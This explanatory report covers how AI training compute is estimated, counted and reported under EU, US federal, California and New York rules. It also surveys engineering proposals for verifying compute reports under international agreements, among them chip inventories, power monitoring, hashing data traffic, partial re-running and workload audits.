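No agreement between states appears to require anyone to report training compute. The Paris Declaration doesn't mention it, and neither does the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in 2024. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes intergovernmental work on AI as growing in breadth and depth in 2025, but much of it concerned autonomous weapons and other military uses. Limits on training exist only as proposals. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks to existing treaties for lessons about when such limits should end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement with thresholds measured in FLOP.

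The evidence comes from American and EU rules. The EU's AI Act is the closest to a multilateral rule, because it sets one threshold for 27 states and makes one body, the European Commission, responsible for enforcing it against developers of general-purpose models. But the member states had created the Commission and a common court long before the Act, so it is better evidence on how to write a reporting procedure than on how to get rival governments to trust whoever runs it.

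### Two ways to estimate the total

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the work its chips did. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method.

For many language models, the design-based estimate is a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations.

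Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's pilot, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the 10²⁶ threshold in American rules. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes the same figure to RTR, the Austrian regulator.

The chip-based method multiplies four quantities:

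C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed, and U their utilisation, the share of that peak they actually reached. Meta's documentation for Llama gives 30.84 million hours of chip time, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, on Nvidia H100s with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. At 40 per cent, the result is

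(1.11 × 10¹¹) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 16 per cent more than the first estimate, perhaps because the chip time includes interruptions and some work outside the main run. The two methods put Llama on the same side of each threshold. However, all the inputs came from Meta, so this agreement doesn't show that Meta's figures are right. Checking them independently is a separate engineering problem.

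#### Where the methods go wrong

Some models use only part of their network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if 37 billion parameters are counted, a third of the EU threshold, and 6.0 × 10²⁵ if all 671 billion are counted, six times the threshold. The first figure is correct. The Commission offers the short formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, and a treaty that printed the formula without this condition would misclassify DeepSeek-V3.

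The formula also omits the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage. According to a footnote in the Commission's guidelines, this work is negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage. Practically every language model meets that condition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which the footnote cites, uses the width of the model's layers instead of the number of parameters. For Llama, that width is 16,384, so the omitted work adds about 4 per cent to the formula's result for passages of 8,192 tokens but about two-thirds for passages of 131,072. A developer who relied on the footnote could seriously underestimate the compute used in a training run on very long documents.

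The most common mistake with the chip-based method is using the peak speed for the wrong numerical precision. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that trains in 8 bits but enters the 16-bit peak speed could report about half the true total.

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, its error is within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8.0 × 10²⁴ could have an actual total of 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the threshold of 10²⁵. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the model could be on either side of the threshold. American and Soviet seismologists had the same difficulty with explosions near 150 kilotons, but they were measuring each other's explosions, whereas the developer makes the only estimate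 of its own compute and has fewer duties if that estimate is below the threshold.

### What the total includes

The Commission's guidelines count training compute in two ways. The first includes only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. It applies to a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. In one example from the guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below this threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. In another, a model with only 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

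For the 10²⁵ threshold, developers must add up all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities. An invented example shows how much the definition matters. A developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. It then uses a private model with 400 billion parameters to write 2 trillion tokens of practice problems, keeps the best tenth, and includes it in 500 billion tokens of fine-tuning data. Writing text doesn't adjust the parameters, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training.

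| Work | FLOP | Counts towards the EU's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing the practice problems it kept | 0.16 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing the practice problems it discarded | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Safety tests | 0.1 × 10²⁴ | No |

The EU total is 1.03 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. Without the discarded problems it would be 8.9 × 10²⁴, and with every item in the table it would be 1.24 × 10²⁵. The Commission includes discarded text because the developer had to generate all the text to find the best tenth. It leaves out failed experiments because they improve a model only through what the staff learn from them.

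Publishing the practice problems would bring the same model back below the threshold, at 8.7 × 10²⁴. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other text on the internet. This exemption makes sense for text other people have published, but it also lets a developer reduce its total by publishing its own synthetic data. Few developers may want to do this, since their competitors could then use the data.

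The guidelines also suggest that a developer can leave out the compute from an abandoned training run if it starts again from scratch. If it starts the new run from the old weights, it must include the compute that produced them.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. If the invented developer had distilled its model from Llama 3.1 405B, it would not add Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to its own total, although some of its model's abilities would come from that training.

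#### Models that another company changes

When one company modifies another's model, it normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it must instead apply a limit of a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For Llama, that limit is about a quarter as high, which gives companies a reason to ask for the original total.

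The guidelines treat later training by the original developer as part of the same model, so the compute used for that training counts towards the model's total. They don't specify how to count successive changes by different companies. If three companies in turn each added 30 per cent of the original compute, together they would have added 90 per cent, but none would have crossed the one-third threshold.

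### Who has to state a figure

Some laws require a developer to tell an authority how much compute it used. Others use compute only to determine which developers they cover. A developer covered by the second kind has to estimate its total but may not have to share the estimate with anyone.

#### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report how they protected the training process, who held the model's weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. The order didn't list the compute total among the items to report.

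The order required owners of computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at that threshold would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Each quarter, companies would have had to notify the Bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. The Bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. A notification would have shown that a run was above the threshold, but not necessarily by how much.

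President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the Bureau never finalised the rule. The White House had said a year earlier that it was already requiring developers to report, but it published no figures, so the episode provides little evidence on how companies calculated them. It does show that a reporting system based on an executive order can end in a day, and an international body that depended on those reports would have lost its American data.

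#### The EU's notification

According to the guidelines, the notice that developers must send the Commission within two weeks should state total training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵. Developers usually reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to send the notice then if the estimate is above the threshold. Developers whose estimates are lower must keep tracking their totals.

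A developer that contests its model's classification might submit test scores, or predicted scores if it hasn't finished training. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have removed the danger, because it regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties rather than a reason for exemption. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the developer.

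The EU can also obtain compute figures for some smaller models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models must document the computational resources they used and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. An official could use it to check a developer's claim that a model's training compute was just under 10²⁵. But the requirement doesn't apply to freely licensed open models below that threshold, which include some of the most efficient models.

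#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes retraining, as noted in the Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026). The statute names the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other important modifications, but not the production of synthetic data. The invented model's total would probably be 8.7 × 10²⁴ under that definition, compared with 1.03 × 10²⁵ under the EU's. If every quantity were ten times larger, the model would be below 10²⁶ under California's definition and above it under the EU's.

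California requires developers above its compute threshold to publish information about a model before releasing it and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require any developer to state its compute total. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

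New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 and also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide who is covered. The version legislators passed in June 2025 defined covered models by cost as well as compute, and it included models distilled from a covered model if the distillation compute cost more than 5 million dollars. That version would therefore have covered some models that count as small in the EU. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, partly by adopting its revenue test.

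| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Must developers state a model's training total? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological models | Not listed; cluster capacity was | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US draft rule of 2024 | 10²⁶ | Not necessarily | Never finalised |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Yes, with the method | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
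| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | No | Applies from January 2027 |

Linking the state laws to an international system would therefore take more than a common threshold. California could ask companies whether its law covers them and pass the answers to a partner, but to share comparable compute totals it would need a new reporting requirement or the companies' consent.

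### What the Commission has done so far

Companies have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, but for the first year it couldn't penalise those that didn't. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, evaluate models itself, demand changes or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

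The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. The dates may differ because Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, confirmed the requests on 29 August, according to Huxiu.

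Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the figure of more than 30 companies to the safety questions, and adds that some were Chinese. The Commission hasn't published the list of recipients, and receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

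The topics Mondaq describes do not include compute totals. The Commission may already have had those totals from notifications, or it may have considered safety more urgent after that summer's incidents.

The public also can't tell how many developers have notified the Commission. The law requires a regularly updated public list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection (European Commission, *Article 52*). Neither that list nor a count of notifications appears to have been public by early December 2026. Outsiders could compare such a list with their own estimates. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated in June 2025 that more than 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

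A short list would not by itself prove that developers are evading the rules. Models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, don't have to comply until August 2027. The Commission may also have accepted some developers' arguments that their models don't belong on the list.

Part of the enforcement procedure is still unfinished. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. A company under investigation could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. This addresses disputes over who may read sensitive evidence, but the advisers might be unable to tell the company what the evidence contains.

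The Commission is in a stronger position on compute than on safety. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Commission has to enforce rules that rely partly on developers' own definitions, including what counts as safe and when to stop testing. For compute, it can at least require developers to report a figure and the method used to calculate it, then compare both with the guidelines.

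The EU's rules have a larger gap for models that a company never releases. The AI Act applies to models "placed on the market", and Huxiu argues that this may leave out models still in testing, including those that broke into Hugging Face in July. The guidelines narrow the gap slightly by including internal use that is essential to providing others with a product or service, or that affects people's rights in the EU. California's definition of a developer includes companies that have only begun training, but most of the state's disclosure duties also begin at release.

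### Whether compute still tracks capability

Even the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities. Digital Magazin repeats the common criticism that an efficient model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it.

DeepSeek's models are among the clearest evidence for the criticism. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but in the company's own tests it solved 90.2 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, against Llama's 73.8 per cent. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, built from V3 by reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a harder mathematics competition, while V3 scored 39.2. According to DeepSeek's later paper in *Nature*, the additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 per cent of what V3 had required. Even with this addition, R1's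 total training compute was far below 10²⁵ FLOP.

Part of the compute behind DeepSeek's results may appear in another company's total. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would be a form of distillation. If so, the comparison understates the compute needed to develop such abilities for the first time. This is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because the later model is just as capable despite using less compute.

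Run-time compute creates a different problem because it can improve a model's results without adding to its training compute. A model the size of Llama performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write an answer of 500 tokens, and a hundred times as many if it first reasons for 50,000 tokens. An early version of R1 scored 71.0 per cent on the same competition with one attempt per problem and, with no further training, 86.7 per cent when the testers took the most common of 64 answers. The EU's definition counts only compute used before deployment, although it would include run-time compute that a developer used to produce private training data.

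The largest developers have not always used more training compute for each new model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages of training, where it could make progress faster. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so the drop may be temporary. OpenAI didn't publish the totals, which is a reason to require developers to report them.

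#### Changing the threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that governments can revise them. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law and can add benchmarks or other indicators. But it is hard to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. The EU would have to lower it to about a third of the present figure to cover DeepSeek-V3, and would then also cover many less capable models. Yet it would have to raise the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable.

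*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10²⁶. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the workload steady, and officials would not have to choose new numbers. But someone would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers increasingly keep secret. The threshold would also stop covering older models that remain dangerous.

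#### Adding other criteria

The EU already uses other criteria alongside compute. The Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk based on its size, training data, test results or number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it has overlooked.

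These powers could cover a model like R1, but they are harder to share between governments because one government could dispute another's tests as well as its judgement. Compute would still be a useful common first filter, and each government could add models by its own criteria.

#### Reporting by developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the largest developers as companies, for example those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development. These companies would have duties covering all their work, whether or not a model crossed a compute threshold. This would deal better with unreleased models and with abilities that come from many small improvements. The revenue test in California's law is a partial step in this direction, although the law still applies only to developers with a model above 10²⁶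 operations of training compute.

A test based on spending would miss a small company that distils a powerful model cheaply. Governments would also have to agree on how to count spending by subsidiaries, state laboratories and cloud partners, which may be as contentious as counting FLOP. But a treaty could combine the two approaches by using spending to identify developers and then requiring them to report compute totals for all their large training runs, including those below the compute threshold and those they don't intend to release. Regulators could then see whether abilities were rising while the totals stayed flat, which they couldn't do if developers reported only the models above the threshold.

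## Engineering studies: can compute reports be checked?

Developers take the compute totals they report from their own records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical means of checking such figures. Checking them requires a second quantity that the developer can't simply make up, such as the number of chips in a building or the electricity they used. *Verifying Rules on Large-Scale NN Training via Compute Monitoring* (2023) made an early case for this approach, arguing that training a large model takes so many specialised chips that it leaves physical evidence.

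A developer can misdescribe the work done on chips the auditor knows about, or it can leave some chips out of the report. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides an auditor's job into checking for these two problems. Most methods help with only one of them.

### Finding a second figure

Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a chip inventory limits how much computation the site can have done. If the developer reports a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure is possible, but the developer still has to explain what the chips did for the other 70 per cent of the time.

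Inspectors could count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to check that no one removes any. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, compares this to inspections under the START nuclear arms treaties in its March 2026 *Summary*. A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres from the server. But today's chips don't protect their secret keys well enough to stop a well-resourced state from faking the answer.

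Governments already collect part of an inventory for other reasons. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes the American rule of 16 November 2026, which requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Exporters can ship to American-owned sites in five countries without a licence if they report the shipments monthly. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The rule is meant to limit China's computing power, and even if enforced, it would not give China or anyone else a count they could use.

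Power consumption gives a rough check on how heavily the chips were used. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need as much as 70 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. If the developer says half of them were idle but the meter shows nearly full power all month, something is wrong with the report. But Ansari points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way.

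Software can detect AI training more accurately by combining power data with network traffic and other signals. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs can be false alarms when training runs are rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs. The tests also took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users trying to fool them.

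#### Records and re-running

For billing, cloud companies already record how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long. If a developer rents its chips, an auditor can compare its report with those records. Developers that own their data centres keep the only records themselves, so the auditor needs some assurance that they didn't write the records after the fact.

A hash can provide that assurance. It is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting devices on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre to hash everything that passes. The auditor keeps the hashes and learns almost nothing from them. It can later request the data behind some of the hashes. That data goes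 to a secure facility, which checks whether it matches the hashes and whether the work complied with the rules. The aim is to make it infeasible for a developer to get the results of undeclared work out of the data centre.

An auditor can also repeat part of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model during training, so the auditor can pick a stretch between two copies at random, run it again with the same code and data, and see whether the result matches. If a share f of the stretches is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

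1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 6 per cent of the stretches of the run are false, an auditor who checks 50 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch. If only 1 per cent are false, that chance falls to 39 per cent, and the auditor needs about 300 checks to bring it back to 95 per cent. For a run of 10,000 stretches of equal length, 300 checks take only 3 per cent of the compute used in the original run.

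The formula assumes that a false stretch always fails the check. But different types of chips round numbers differently, and the same training run can end with different weights on each, so the auditor has to allow some difference. The more difference the auditor allows, the easier it is to pass off a false record. Re-running also confirms only the work that the developer declared.

#### People

Training a large model takes many employees, and some of them would know about a false report. Auditors can interview them, and governments can protect and reward those who come forward. As a first estimate, the same formula gives a 64 per cent chance that somebody speaks if 50 people know and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of speaking. With ten people, the chance is 18 per cent. But their choices aren't independent if the state that ordered the deception can threaten them all.

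The methods differ in how much they reveal and in how close they are to use.

| Method | What the inspected party gives away | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Size and location of sites, and whatever inspectors see inside | Yes, where the host admits inspectors |
| Remote location checks | Rough location | No; chips need better protection |
| Power meters | How busy a site is over time | Yes for whole sites; tamper-detecting meters on chips are a proposal |
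| Providers' billing records | Customers' names and chip use | Yes, one provider at a time |
| Hashed data traffic | Very little until the auditor asks for the data | No; a design |
| Partial re-running | Code, data and weights, inside a secure cluster | Not between rivals, who lack a cluster they both trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the employee knows | Yes, with precedents in other industries |

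### Adding the methods together

None of these methods is enough on its own against a determined state, so the larger studies examine how to combine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. It considers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and it assumes that the inspected state wants to hide a violation and that inspectors may not take its models, data or code.

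Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The first is a set of security features inside the chips that would log what each chip does. Two more use devices outside the chips, with one layer tapping the cables between chips and the other using sensors to measure properties such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering by national agencies. Each layer, if fully built, could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to hide a violation.

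The benefit of using several layers depends heavily on whether they fail independently, and Baker and colleagues describe them as "largely independent". Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six layers misses half of all violations. If their failures are independent, the whole system misses one violation in 64. But whistleblowers, interviews and informers all depend on people being willing to talk, and a government that frightens its engineers may silence all three at once. If those three count as one layer, the system misses one violation in 16.

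Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that determined states could get around the chip features and outside devices until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers still need, among other things, tamper-proof enclosures, a way to predict how much power a declared job should use, and small clusters that rivals can guard together. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues also warn that a verification system could leak secrets and concentrate power, so they would restrict it to very large computing projects.

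#### Access instead of technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about an early start. Their survey dates from November 2024 and was released more widely as a preprint in June 2025; MIRI has a plain-language summary. They reviewed the literature and consulted experts on three tasks: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and checking that the model being evaluated is the real one. They also assume that the opponent is a capable state, but they add the assumption that governments badly want the agreement to work.

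With that assumption, physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors who can enter a building don't need chips that report their own location. Another of the survey's examples is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips can still run models that answer users' questions, which takes little communication between groups, but they can't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

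For other data centres, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of jobs, the verifier confirms as many as it can, and the operator argues that too few hours remain for a violation. In the example above, suppose the verifier confirms 65 million of the 72 million chip-hours. The other 7 million would be enough for about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That gap would be acceptable for a single month under a treaty that prohibits undeclared runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but not under one with the EU's threshold.

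Compute is harder to account for if a developer can spread training over many sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic that cloud providers could detect when customers split up jobs to avoid a rule, but their method depends on assumptions about what providers can see.

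Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, but also that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed need years of research first. Both can be true only if governments open their data centres, and Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control predicts that rivals will often refuse. The survey assumes there is political will, but a lack of it stopped many of the older agreements.

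### Ready at home, unready for a treaty

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. He reviewed research published since 2022 and adapted a common engineering scale for technology readiness. The highest-rated measures have already been built or at least prototyped. "Near-term" measures need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating.

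| Measure | Ansari's rating | Use or weakness in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Deployable now | Omit chips that a developer owns and don't cover several providers at once |
| Software that classifies jobs | Deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion | Untested against a state that wants to mislead it |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide their work among providers or countries |
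| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Can help find large clusters, but not show what they do |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Among the measures a treaty needs most |

The ratings are lower when the parties trust each other less. A national regulator can use billing records because the provider is subject to its law and can be punished for lying. A treaty partner has no such authority over the provider, so it needs evidence from the hardware itself. Ansari finds that the measures most important for treaties, including operation counters on chips and mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model, are also the least mature.

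H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters would need adapting before they could be used to check compute reports. Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari thinks adapted counters could soon be useful to domestic regulators if companies cooperate. For stronger assurance, he favours a second processor in a sealed enclosure, which would monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. Nobody has established how much this would slow the chip down. In a third design, about 10,000 tiny security blocks spread across the chip would stop it from working once it had done a licensed amount of computing. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors, but they would have no protective enclosure.

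Ansari would settle for treaty hardware that shows when someone has interfered with it, as the IAEA's seals do, and doesn't think it has to be impossible to break into. This standard is easier to meet, but the parties then need a rule for what happens after a seal is broken and a good way to tell sabotage from an accident.

Ansari overstates the evidence when he writes that the American order of 2023 demonstrated that governments can administer compute reporting. No public figures show how well the order worked.

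### From a workload log to a public disclosure

Auditing all of a company's computing power use would remove the need to single out one training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes a four-step scheme for such an audit. Dean and Larsen belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI by moving chips from research to other uses. The audit would show whether companies had moved them.

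First, the company records every job in a database, with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the period and the person or account responsible. Research jobs also need a record of the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents they started. For jobs in which a model answers questions, the company records the model, the number of tokens and usually the transcript. It can't supply transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their data, so the auditor has less evidence for checking those jobs.

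Next, staff convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs with the help of AI. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that this distinction is hard to make. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses a similar problem and recommends rules that are practical and hard to game but don't discourage companies from managing risks. For example, a company that had to count safety tests against a limit might run fewer of them.

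In the third step, the company would publicly disclose how it uses its computing power, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64 per cent goes to capabilities research, 19 per cent to customers, 4 per cent to monitoring for misuse and 4 per cent to other research, while 7 per cent is idle. The remaining 2 per cent serves customers whose data the company then uses for training, which brings the capabilities share to 66 per cent. The company would also publish its method, conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

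The company would describe perhaps 30 projects from the research it had classified as harmless, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of that research by compute were really capabilities work, the sample would include at least one such project about 96 per cent of the time. Readers would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from the company's description.

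Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, from a system audit over a limited period to continuous checks that can withstand deception. According to the paper, even the best outside assessments still lack features that are normal in older industries. Dean and Larsen's scheme would need a level of assurance near the top of that scale.

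The disclosure would cover failed experiments and models a company never releases, both of which the EU's compute total leaves out. It would not directly give a particular model's training compute. Dean and Larsen's list requires the model's name for every kind of job except research, so an auditor would have to work out that figure from the code, the datasets and the links between jobs.

#### What the 6 per cent rests on

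Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around the limits. They identify seven weaknesses, some in the logging and others in the classification. Two of these can arise without anyone deciding to lie: the use of outside computing power and the misclassification of research. They claim that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under such pressure.

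That figure is a forecast for Dean and Larsen's proposed system, not the measured error of an audit. Its accuracy depends on how well the additional measures close the seven gaps, which only a trial could show. In reposting the proposal on their group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". A trial could borrow from the OPCW's control samples. The company would plant a known number of false entries in its log, and the auditor would have to find them without being told how many there were.

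Even if the 6 per cent figure is right, it leaves 4.3 million of the example's 72 million chip-hours unaccounted for. At the same utilisation as before, H100s would perform about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that many hours, nearly twice what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. If the error ran in the same direction for two months, the missing computation could exceed the EU's threshold.

A treaty would also have to specify what the 6 per cent error is a share of. Larsen and Dean discuss limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's computing power, which in the example is 10.8 million chip-hours. If the error is 6 per cent of all computing, actual research use could be 15.1 million chip-hours, or 40 per cent above the limit. If it is 6 per cent of the reported research, the excess is at most about 0.65 million chip-hours.

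An audit of known chips also can't show how much computing is done on unknown ones. In a month, 10,000 undeclared chips would add 7.2 million chip-hours, more than the whole allowance for error. Lifland therefore wants auditors to verify the company's chip inventory as well as its chip use.

Whether the remaining error is acceptable is a political question. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty of that year left out underground tests.

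### What engineers have built so far

All four studies rest on analysis, and none of them ran a verification system in a working data centre.

Some of the tools for checking compute reports work, such as billing records, electricity meters and, when users cooperate, software that recognises training jobs. Recent chips also offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that each keeps secret from the other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks confidential computing can already support some kinds of verification, but is probably not secure against every state's capabilities.

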